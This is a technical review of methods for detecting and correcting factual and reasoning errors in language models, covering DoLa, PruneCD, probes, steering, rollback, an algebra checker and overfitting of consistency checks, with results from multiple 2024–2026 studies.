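DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in its original tests on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions. On LLaMA-33B, however, the improvement came from answering more often, as the share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 38.1% to 8.2%. Truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, because refusals count as true and some of the answers that replaced them were false. When asked about the effects of red shoes, for example, LLaMA-33B declined to comment, but with DoLa it claimed that they make hiding more difficult. On LLaMA-7B, which rarely refused to begin with, truthfulness rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

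Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of refusals. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports results for DoLa on ten models. The table gives accuracy with and without DoLa for seven of them. MC1 is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the right answer has the highest score.

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | FACTOR, Wikipedia | FACTOR, news |
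|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 → 34.6 | 58.3 → 62.1 | 58.2 → 61.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 30.5 | 62.5 → 66.2 | 60.7 → 62.5 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4 → 32.0 | 68.3 → 69.0 | 62.5 → 63.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 33.3 | 72.1 → 70.4 | 62.8 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 → 35.1 | 60.6 → 64.6 | 75.9 → 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 → 35.6 | 63.9 → 67.4 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 27.1 → 34.3 | 52.4 → 40.4 | 67.7 → 46.5 |

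Most of the changes are improvements, but their size varies widely. LLaMA-33B's gain on TruthfulQA is about 13 of 817 questions. In Chuang and colleagues' own run, DoLa lowered the same model's MC1 from 31.7 to 30.5. The set-ups differed slightly, since Sakai and colleagues stored the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. With results this close, it isn't clear that DoLa helps LLaMA-33B on this measure.

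DoLa raised Gemma-2-2B's MC1 score on TruthfulQA by 7.2 points but lowered its FACTOR accuracy by 12.0 points on Wikipedia passages and 21.2 points on news. Anyone who had tuned and tested DoLa only on TruthfulQA would have missed this drop. Sakai and colleagues report it but don't explain it.

Some of DoLa's largest gains are on another TruthfulQA measure, MC2, the share of probability that goes to true answers. MC2 can rise even if the model ranks a false answer first as often as before. In Chuang and colleagues' test of LLaMA-33B, MC2 rose from 49.5 to 62.3 while MC1 fell.

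Sakai and colleagues also tried choosing the layer by its attention instead of its predicted tokens. One version picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. Another picks the layer that spreads its attention most widely over the text, and a third picks the layer that concentrates it most. On LLaMA-7B, subtracting the predictions of the layer with the most concentrated attention gave a higher MC2 than DoLa (62.8 compared with 56.5) but a slightly lower MC1. On Mistral-7B, all the versions scored within 0.2 points of DoLa on TruthfulQA. None of them prevented the drop in Gemma-2-2B's FACTOR scores.

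The choice of layer also affects which questions the model gets right. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa and the version with widely spread attention were both right on only 150 questions. Only DoLa was right on another 111, and only the other version was right on another 87. If contrastive decoding simply revealed facts the model already knew, we would expect the two to agree more often.

### When the earlier prediction is nearly flat

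Contrastive decoding works only if the earlier prediction favours some plausible tokens over others. If $q_M$ gives every token the same probability, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, and the output is the same as without DoLa.

Yu and colleagues found something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 trivia prompts, the earlier layer's prediction that DoLa subtracted had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final layer's prediction. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln 128{,}000 \approx 11.76$, and the earlier prediction was almost uniform. On average, its top 25 tokens included only 0.43 of the final layer's top 25.

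On the full trivia test, DoLa made little difference, with 67.3% exact matches compared with 67.0% for greedy decoding. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, it raised informativeness from 42.0% to 66.5% but lowered truthfulness from 88.9% to 79.1%. LLaMA-33B showed a similar trade-off. Even if an earlier layer gives nearly equal probability to every token, its prediction can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are close. One different token early in a reply can turn a refusal into an answer.

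Yu and colleagues' own method, PruneCD, skips a few middle layers but runs the rest, including the last ones. To choose the layers, they remove one at a time and see which removals do the most harm to accuracy on TruthfulQA. The resulting prediction had an average entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. They score tokens by

$$\log q_N(v) - \lambda \log q_{\text{pruned}}(v)$$

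where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast. DoLa corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, while PruneCD uses 0.1 to 0.3 on most tasks. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the final ranking more influence. In the "Seattle" example, "Olympia" would still win at $\lambda = 0.2$ but not at 0.1.

On the same model, PruneCD raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 77.2% to 81.4%, compared with 78.2% for DoLa. On trivia it reached only 67.5%, so its much more informative contrast barely improved factual recall. Its largest gain was on open-ended TruthfulQA, where the score for true and informative answers rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. Part of this gain came because PruneCD often made the model say "I have no comment" and then explain why it was unsure, which the test counts as both true and informative.

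*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also subtracts the output of a weakened run of the same model. The weakened run keeps every layer but blocks attention to punctuation in the early layers and to content words in the middle ones. With those words blocked, Llama 2 7B named sumo instead of baseball as Japan's most popular sport. The subtraction lowers the scores of tokens that the weakened run favours. Like PruneCD, LayerCake doesn't read predictions from layers that may not yet have produced usable ones.

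### When to trust an earlier layer and when to subtract it

Early exit and contrastive decoding correct different errors. Suppose one right token and one wrong token both pass DoLa's filter. Let $g_M$ be the log of the ratio of the right token's probability to the wrong token's at the earlier layer, and $g_N$ the same quantity at the final layer. The model's normal output is right when $g_N > 0$, early exit is right when $g_M > 0$, and subtraction with $\lambda = 1$ is right when $g_N > g_M$.

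| From the earlier to the final layer | Original output | Early exit | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right token loses its lead | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong token leads throughout, by less at the end | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong token leads throughout, by more at the end | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Right token gains the lead | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Right token leads throughout, by less at the end | Right | Right | Wrong |
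| Right token leads throughout, by more at the end | Right | Right | Right |

Early exit and subtraction cannot both fix the same error in the table, and they would not both spoil the same right answer. Early exit helps when the right token loses its lead in later layers, which wrong examples in a prompt can cause, as they did in GPT-J. Subtraction helps when the right token gains on the wrong one without overtaking it, as "Olympia" did with "Seattle". Early exit would undo a late rescue, in which the right token takes the lead in later layers.

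Anyone with access to the hidden states and a few hundred labelled questions can count how often each pattern occurs, then use the break-even condition for overrides to judge whether either method is worth using.

Early exit is most promising when the prompt may contain wrong examples, the answer is one of a few labels, and the model does well without the examples. If the examples are already suspect, deleting them is simpler. Subtraction suits short factual answers where a familiar wrong answer ranks first in earlier layers and the final layer gives the top candidates nearly equal probability. It also needs an earlier prediction that doesn't spread probability evenly across tokens. In long passages, subtraction could change a correct token wherever several tokens pass the filter.

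## Why errors are easier to detect than to correct

A probe can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones very well and still be little help in correcting the wrong ones. Correcting an error also requires the right answer, which may be many tokens long. Several studies from 2026 measured both detection and correction on the same models, and most could detect far more errors than they could correct.

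### Missed hazards in medical triage

The widest gap between detection and correction comes from a medical task. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. The models had to classify each one by whether it contained a clinical hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and recommend what to do about it. Physicians had labelled 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. A program counted a hazard as caught if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen2.5-7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and Steerling-8B caught 51 (35%).

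A linear probe on Qwen's hidden states separated hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to make the models' replies catch more hazards:

- *Concept steering.* Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. They picked the 20 concepts most closely linked to each type of hazard and fixed their strength.
- *Feature steering.* They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of learned features, on one of Qwen's middle layers. They then set the 20 features most typical of hazards to their average level in the cases Qwen had caught.
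- *Activation patching.* They used the logit lens to choose layer 22 of Qwen. There they added a vector that points from the average hidden state for missed hazards to the average for caught ones.
- *Probe-guided steering.* They added the same kind of vector at layer 23, where the probe worked best.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
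| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Probe-guided steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Probe-guided steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In the best result, steering raised the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80, but Qwen still missed 60 of the 79 it had originally missed. Even that gain is uncertain, because the steering vector came from the same 144 hazards it was tested on, and Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could finish a random control at strength 10. The counts also leave out the benign cases, where steering may have caused more false alarms.

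The results for Steerling-8B look much like chance. Basu and colleagues sampled its replies from the model's probabilities, so a second run would have changed some verdicts even without steering. At baseline, the model detected 36% of the 132 hazards. If it had drawn a new reply for each hazard and caught it with that same probability, it would have fixed 36% of the misses and lost 64% of the catches. Setting random concepts to zero fixed 31% and lost 62%.

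Feature steering had no effect in any condition, even with random features at the same layer. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But adding a random direction at layer 23 changed 14 verdicts, so Qwen does not compensate for every change. A programming error that kept the edit from reaching the model would also explain the lack of any effect.

### How much of the gap is real

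Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's hidden states and its replies. They subtract Qwen's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (0.982), which is a different kind of measure. In accuracy over all 400 cases, the probe scored 96.3% and Qwen 70.3%.

The phrase list also missed a lot of good advice, because Qwen often wrote about the patient in the third person ("contact the patient's healthcare provider"). Refining the list raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 errors the interventions were supposed to fix were probably not errors. The steering vector depends on the same list, so it may point partly toward using the listed phrases rather than toward better triage.

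The probe, for its part, may have relied on wording. It already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the first layer tested, before the model could have worked out very much. The source of a case was also a strong clue, since 132 of the 144 hazards came from cases written by a physician and 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of

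$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{132}{144} + \tfrac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The probe did better than that, so it must have picked up more than the source. But a direction that distinguishes a physician's prose from a patient's does not help steer the model toward the right advice.

### Getting the first token right

The steering vectors in the triage test pointed toward a general kind of reply. A more direct edit raises the score of the right token itself. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this edit on eight models of one to eight billion parameters, using 500 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset.

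Let $w_a$ be the readout's row for the right first token $a$, $u_a$ the same row scaled to length 1, and $\tilde h$ the rescaled final hidden state. Then

$$z_a = \lVert w_a \rVert \, (u_a^\top \tilde h), \qquad \tilde h' = \tilde h + (T - u_a^\top \tilde h)\,u_a$$

The second formula is the edit. Ruscio and Thompson call $u_a^\top \tilde h$ the answer's support, and the edit sets it to a target $T$, the median support among answers the same model gets right.

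The edit put the right first token ahead in 83–92% of failures, while a random push of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. The edit can't be used to correct a model in use, because the program has to know the right token already. The result also doesn't show that low support originally caused the error, as Ruscio and Thompson point out. A token given the support of a typical winner will usually win, whatever went wrong before.

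Lowering the support of the wrong token to the level that runners-up normally have when the model is right put the right token first in only 3–8% of failures. Knowing which token is wrong therefore doesn't help much in correcting the error, even with full control over that token's score.

The failures were also no easier to repair when the right token was decodable. Ruscio and Thompson call a failure *readable* if the middle layers favour the right first token over the first tokens of up to eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities. A trained probe found 27–31% of failures readable, and a probe trained on random labels found 10–15%. Guessing among nine candidates would succeed 11% of the time. Using the logit lens to judge readability, they then paired readable failures with unreadable ones in which the right answer had lost by a similar margin. The edit worked less often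 on the readable failures in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although three of the differences could be due to chance.

The biggest loss came after the first token. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation and let the models write the rest, the first token was right in 83–93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5–38.0%. So at most 35–45% of the recovered first tokens, depending on the model, led to a right answer.

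For example, suppose the right answer is Alexander Pope and the model is about to write "William Wordsworth". The edit makes it write "Alexander" instead, but that is only the first token of the answer. The model still has to produce the rest, and it may write "Alexander Dumas".

Longer answers are harder to correct. If each token is right with probability $q$ when all the earlier ones are right, an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $q^n$. At $q = 0.9$, that is 90% for one token, 59% for five and 12% for 20.

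A program could check every token, as the addition check does, instead of only the first. But this is harder in ordinary prose, where the right token depends on how the sentence began, than in a sum, where each position has one right digit and only nine wrong ones, whatever words surround it. An answer about Connecticut's capital can correctly start with "Hartford" or "The", so the probe has no single right token to learn for that position. Each override also makes the model continue from text it would not have written, which the probe may not have seen in training.

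The missing support can come from another version of the same prompt. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model in which one format or instruction gave the right answer and the other failed. They copied the residual stream from the successful run to the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the copied state came from a different question. The practical use is limited because anyone who knew which prompt had succeeded could use its answer directly.

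### When a few fixed labels make correction easy

Correction is much easier when the answer is one of a few labels and a single bias causes most of the errors. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave models logic problems whose answer was true, false or unknown. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. The three answers were equally common, so its accuracy was 33.3%, while a probe on its hidden states was right 83.0% of the time.

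Yan and colleagues added a fixed offset $c_y$ to the score $s_y(x)$, the log-probability that the model would write label $y$ after problem $x$:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \big[s_y(x) + c_y\big]$$

Only the differences between offsets matter, so one can stay at zero. The other two were chosen so that, on a separate set of unlabelled problems, each answer came up about a third of the time. On one problem whose right answer was "true", for example, the model gave "unknown" a score of −3.49 and "true" a score of −5.89, with "false" slightly lower still. The offset for "unknown" was zero, so its score didn't change. An offset of 3.25 raised "true" to −2.64, which put it first. "False" got a smaller offset of 1.55 and stayed last.

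The method is the three-label version of moving Qwen3-0.6B's threshold to its median margin. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2% with offsets fitted on 1,000 unlabelled problems, and to an average of 58.0% with 25. On ProofWriter, which states similar problems in more natural language, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%. Randomly reassigning the corrected labels among the problems gave much lower accuracy, so the scores must contain information about individual problems, and the gain doesn't come only from a more even mix of answers.

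This setting is favourable to correction. The method doesn't have to find an answer among thousands of tokens or write a long one, and it applies the same two numbers to every problem. The model also started with so many wrong answers that a correction could spoil many right ones and still raise accuracy. On the first set of problems, the offsets fixed 371 of 667 wrong answers (56%) and spoiled 102 of 333 right ones (31%). At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would drop to 68%.

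The offsets also depend on knowing how common each answer is. Suppose that 90% of the problems in real use had the answer "unknown", but the offsets still made each label come up a third of the time. At most 43% of the predictions could then be right, whereas always answering "unknown" would score 90%. Yan and colleagues found that moderate errors in the assumed shares reduced the gains for the larger Qwen3.5 models but didn't eliminate them. They say the method is not a solution when the true shares are unbalanced or unknown.

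The correction doesn't help every model. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 33.3% to 47.7% on ProofWriter, but two Pythia models showed no reliable gain. On ANLI, a harder test of whether one text follows from another, Qwen3.5-9B already scored 63.8%, and the correction didn't improve that. Even when the correction helped, the model still scored lower than the probe. On the first set of problems, Qwen3.5-9B reached 60.2% with the correction, compared with 83.0% for the probe.

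### Detecting a bad step without predicting a wrong answer

In longer solutions, a probe can detect a mistake almost perfectly and still give no information about the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by ten. They tested four models of three to eight billion parameters, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

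A linear probe separated corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.985 in all five set-ups. On kinds of error missing from its training data, its AUROC was always above 0.91. But it could not predict which corrupted contexts would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Its AUROC for that was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

The probe had learned to detect whether the context contained an inserted error. It fired on 96–100% of the corrupted problems, so it could do little to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Most of the wrong final answers also had causes other than the inserted errors. Apart from the one with extended reasoning, the models solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, and the inserted errors lowered that by only a few percentage points.

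Goel and colleagues tried three responses whenever the probe fired. The first asked the model to recheck its work, and the second had it recompute the previous step. The third, *branch-and-pick*, sampled several versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Response | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
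| Ask for a recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Recompute the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 |

Goel and colleagues favour branch-and-pick because it rarely makes a correct answer wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fixed four answers and broke none. If each change were equally likely to fix or break an answer, all four would still be fixes one time in 16. Goel and colleagues estimate that inference with this method takes about ten times as much compute, which is a lot for four corrected answers.

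Recomputing the step reduced the share of problems on which the probe fired to only 32–39%, but accuracy barely rose.

### Revising an answer without improving it

A model may also detect that its answer is wrong without being able to produce a better one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measured error detection and correction separately in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct and then answered again, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

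Based on the reported percentages, the model judged about 560 of its roughly 1,760 wrong first answers to be wrong and endorsed the rest. It changed 856 of the wrong answers, including about a quarter of those it had endorsed. Only around a third of the new answers were right, so the second attempt corrected roughly 15% of the original errors.

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the model's hidden state at the line break just after its answer. Among wrong answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.921 at predicting which ones the model would change, but only 0.614 at predicting which changes would succeed. A combination of the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities was worse at predicting success, scoring 0.475, but 0.614 is still too low to decide reliably which individual revisions to accept.

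The figure was higher for Qwen2.5-7B (0.774), and higher still (0.862) when Gemma had to choose among three labels for the relation between two sentences, tested only on items whose correct label was "neutral". A model that rejects its first choice of three labels has only two left to choose from, whereas on a trivia question it still has a great many possible names.

The model seems to use the information at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues erased the answer from the prompt by replacing its token vectors with averages, and the model lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at only the line break, in one middle layer, brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing the hidden state at the line break had no effect when the answer was intact, so the model can also get the information elsewhere. Unlike a probe, these experiments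 show that an internal signal affects the model's judgement of its own answer. The signal mostly predicts whether the model will try again.

### Rolling back in the middle of a solution

The second attempts in that study came after the model had finished its answer. In a long solution, it may be better to step in earlier, before the model builds on a mistake. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, monitor Llama-3-8B while it solves maths problems. For every token, their method compares the hidden state $h_t$ at layer 16 of 32 with the hidden state for the previous token:

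$$c_t = \frac{h_t^\top h_{t-1}}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

The method acts if $c_t$ is below −0.6 (meaning the two vectors point in very different directions) and the logit lens at that layer spreads its probability over many tokens. It then discards the latest token, adds a steering vector to the hidden state and generates the token again. The steering vector is one of 142 that Gupta and Kumar computed in advance from the differences between hidden states in wrong and correct solutions.

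They compared the method with several baselines on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on the easier word problems of GSM8K:

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 28.8% | 79.8% |
| Constant steering without detection | 29.0% | 80.5% |
| Prompt to check each step | 19.8% | 76.0% |
| Majority vote among 16 solutions | 36.2% | 88.1% |
| Rollback with steering | 44.0% | 81.6% |

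On MATH-500, rollback beat a vote among 16 solutions while using less than a fifth of the tokens (752 per problem against 4,070). It also beat greedy decoding with Llama-3-70B, which scored 35.2% in the paper's test, though published results for that model are around 40–42%. The vote was clearly better on GSM8K, and rollback made no difference on 60 problems from a harder competition.

The large gain on MATH-500 is hard to explain, given how poorly the detector works. On 200 held-out problems, it flagged 26.7% of the wrong solutions and 22.0% of the right ones. Gupta and Kumar describe the design as high-precision because 78.4% of the flagged solutions were wrong. But the three figures imply that about 75% of all the solutions were wrong, so flagging solutions at random would have been almost as precise.

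But the reported significance test implies that rollback corrected 80 of the 356 problems that greedy decoding got wrong and introduced errors in only four of the 144 that it got right. If the detector flagged just 26.7% of the wrong solutions, or about 95, regenerating a token or two would have had to correct 80 of them. The detector may have flagged more wrong solutions in the main test, where 62% of the problems triggered at least one rollback, but then it would probably have triggered rollbacks in many more right solutions too.

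The token counts suggest another explanation. Greedy solutions averaged about 255 tokens, a third as long as those with rollback. Rollbacks can't directly explain the difference, since there were only 1.61 per problem and each one regenerates a single token. Steering may have led the model to write longer solutions. Or the methods may have had different length limits, in which case some greedy solutions would have stopped before reaching an answer. Finishing those would fix many wrong solutions and spoil very few right ones, which is the pattern in the results. Rerunning the methods with equal limits, and adding a run with rollback but no steering, would show how much detection and steering each contribute.

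Gupta and Kumar also found that detection and correction worked best at different layers. Hidden states at layer 14 predicted wrong answers better than those at layer 16 (an AUROC of 0.718 against 0.652), but rollback at layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29.2%. The steering vectors came from layer 16, however, and may not work at layer 14, so computing new ones there would be a fairer test.

### A checker outside the model

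Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, also roll the model back in the middle of a solution, but they detect errors without using hidden states. While the model writes, a program extracts each finished equation and computes both sides with an algebra system. If the two sides differ, the program discards whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a short message that gives the two values and ends "Let me redo that step." The model then continues, and it gets at most three such messages per question.

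They tested this on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Without checker | With checker | Answers with a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The models wrote 6–7% more tokens, mostly because they redid the faulty step. Each check took at most about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among the answers the checker flagged and stayed about the same among the rest, so the gains came from the interventions.

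These gains are smaller than the 15.2 points that Gupta and Kumar report on MATH-500, but the models and problems are different, and it is clearer what produced these gains. Like a calculator, the checker doesn't rely on the model's hidden states, but it can't detect that the model has misread the question or chosen a bad strategy. It could also wrongly flag equations that the model is solving, such as $2x = x + 3$, which holds only when $x = 3$.

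Even so, it is a far better detector than most of the probes in these repair experiments, and it gives the model the exact line that is wrong. The number of wrong answers still fell by only 1.8–14.9%. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model solved in one to three of its other four attempts. The message helped most when the model could already solve the problem but had made a mistake in that attempt.

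### No reported use in deployed systems

None of these studies reports an internal consistency check running in a deployed product. All of them used benchmarks or prepared cases. The triage study used real patient messages, but took them from past records. Companies don't have to publish how they monitor their models, so some may use such checks without saying so.

The studies suggest that two uses would be easiest to justify. Basu and colleagues propose using a probe as a separate monitor that passes doubtful cases to a person instead of steering the model. This would require a probe trained for the particular model and enough people to review the false alarms. Elimelech and colleagues' checker needs no probe and works unchanged with any model whose output it can interrupt and extend, but only where the text contains equations that a program can test.

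## How a check comes to be overfitted

A consistency check can do well in the paper that introduces it and then fail when others use it. The researchers may have picked the layer, threshold or tolerance that did best on the test questions. The probe may have learned something peculiar to its training questions. Or someone may have trained the model, or filtered its outputs, to satisfy the check, which makes the output and the internal reading agree more often without improving the answers.

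### Picking the layer after seeing the answer

In *RAEE*, an early-exit study, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used RoBERTa-large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model chose between "great" and "terrible". In 90.66% of the cases where its final answer was wrong, at least one earlier layer had the right answer, which makes correction look easy.

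The full model was right on 83.60% of the sentences, so always using the best layer would give an accuracy of about 98.5%. But this requires an oracle, someone who picks the layer by looking at the right answer. With only two possible answers, an oracle can hardly fail. Suppose each of the 23 earlier layers guessed independently among $K$ answers. Then

$$P(\text{at least one is right}) = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{23}$$

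This is 99.99999% for two answers and still 91% for ten digits. It becomes small only with a large vocabulary, at about 0.05% for 50,000 tokens.

The measured 90.66% is lower than 23 independent coin flips would give because the layers aren't independent. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers usually favour the same answer. The 23 layers varied about as much as three or four coin flips. Three flips would include at least one right answer 87.5% of the time, and four would do so 93.75% of the time.

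An oracle can succeed even when no layer has any information about the sentence. If one layer always favours "great" and another always favours "terrible", one of them is right every time. In a two-answer task, anyone who knows the final answer is wrong can switch to the other one.

A usable rule has to pick the layer without using the correct answer. RAEE keeps a database of labelled training sentences and records which layers classified each one correctly. For a new sentence, it finds the 12 most similar ones and exits at the layer that did best on them. This raised accuracy on the film reviews from 83.60% to 84.63%, about 7% of the oracle's gain. On another two-label sentiment task, accuracy fell from 79.55% to 68.05%.

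RAEE raised the average score over eight tasks from 54.05 to 63.41. The gains were largest where the full model was weak, as in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy rose from 51.45% to 84.05%. But some of this gain may come from the labels in the database. If a layer predicts "objective" for almost any sentence, it will be right on most objective sentences, and RAEE will choose it whenever a new sentence has mostly objective neighbours. RAEE would then just be copying the neighbours' label. In one of the paper's examples, all 12 retrieved sentences have the same label as the new one. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among the neighbours' labels, which would show how much the layers add.

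Huang and colleagues also seem to have chosen the number of neighbours using their test scores. They tried six values from 2 to 20 and used the one with the best average, 12, for the paper's main results. This did little harm, because every value from 4 to 20 gave an average within about half a point of the best.

It is possible to estimate how much such a search inflates a result. Suppose $M$ settings are equally good, each measured accuracy has a standard error of $s$, and the scores of any two settings have a correlation of $\rho$. The best score will exceed the true accuracy by about

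$$s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_M$$

where $m_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ independent standard normal variables, or 1.54 for ten. With 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, $s$ is about 2 percentage points. The best of ten unrelated settings would then look 3.2 points better than it is. Settings tested on the same questions usually make similar mistakes, and at $\rho = 0.9$ the excess is only 1 point. Wen and colleagues' finer search for a tolerance carries this risk, and so would choosing DoLa's range of layers from its test results.

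Choosing the layer on questions kept separate from the test avoids the problem, but it can give a noticeably lower accuracy. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) score each option in a multiple-choice question by how far its hidden state lies along a fixed direction. To find the direction, they take 50 labelled questions and subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They chose the layer on a fifth of the questions and tested on the rest. For Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the chosen layer gave 44.7% accuracy. The paper also reports 53.2% at a deeper layer, so reporting only the best layer would have given a figure 8.5 points higher.

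### When a probe learns its training questions

Even with a clean split between training and test questions, a probe can rely on a pattern that holds only in one dataset. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a probe trained to predict which multiple-choice option the model would pick. Most of the model's answers were right, so its pick and the right option were usually the same in training. On 155 wrong answers, the probe predicted the right option 69.7% of the time and the model's pick only 17.4%.

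This is less suited to an override than it might seem. When two sampled answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe tracked the difference only 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. It had apparently learned which option a question usually leads to, and almost nothing about the particular answer. A vote among several samples might have corrected many of the same errors.

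*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of whether probes transfer between tasks. The researchers trained linear probes on each of seven datasets to judge whether a model's answer was right, then tested each probe on the other six. They used three models of up to eight billion parameters. The probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions but poorly to and from biology questions and maths word problems.

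Training on more tasks didn't solve this. A probe trained on six datasets still did clearly worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. The researchers also tried to approximate the seventh dataset's probe with a weighted sum of the other six, fitting the weights on the seventh dataset, but this fell short too. So did a more complex detector with 16 small networks, even when they tuned its settings on the seventh dataset.

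Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to probes for different tasks pointing in different directions. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity transferred better. But similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy the probes lost. Low similarity can also arise within a single task. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples from one dataset of comments, and the average similarity between them was only 0.25 (*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, 2025). A hidden state has so many dimensions that different directions can separate the same two groups. A probe's performance on a new task is therefore better evidence of whether it is overfitted than its angle to other probes.

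Armstrong and colleagues also measured performance. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer the model gives the highest probability.

| Source of the direction and test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, tested on biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| ARC, tested on world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
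| ARC, tested on HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag, tested on HellaSwag | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
| ARC, tested on TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, tested on TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction works on history questions, so it must have captured more than scientific vocabulary. But it considerably lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most plausible end to a passage. Poor transfer explains only part of the drop, since a direction trained on HellaSwag itself also lowers accuracy for two of the three models.

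Some of the large gains from the direction fitted to TruthfulQA may come from how that dataset phrases its true answers, many of which deny a popular myth. Scoring the answers without the questions would help show how much of the gain comes from phrasing.

A change of format alone can make a direction useless. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five sampled answers to open trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one among the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the answers being longer and free-form, unlike the short ones the direction came from. They haven't yet tested a direction trained on answers in the new format.

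More training data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help a check generalise. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on trivia stayed near chance on GSM8K's maths problems, regardless of the number of questions used in training.

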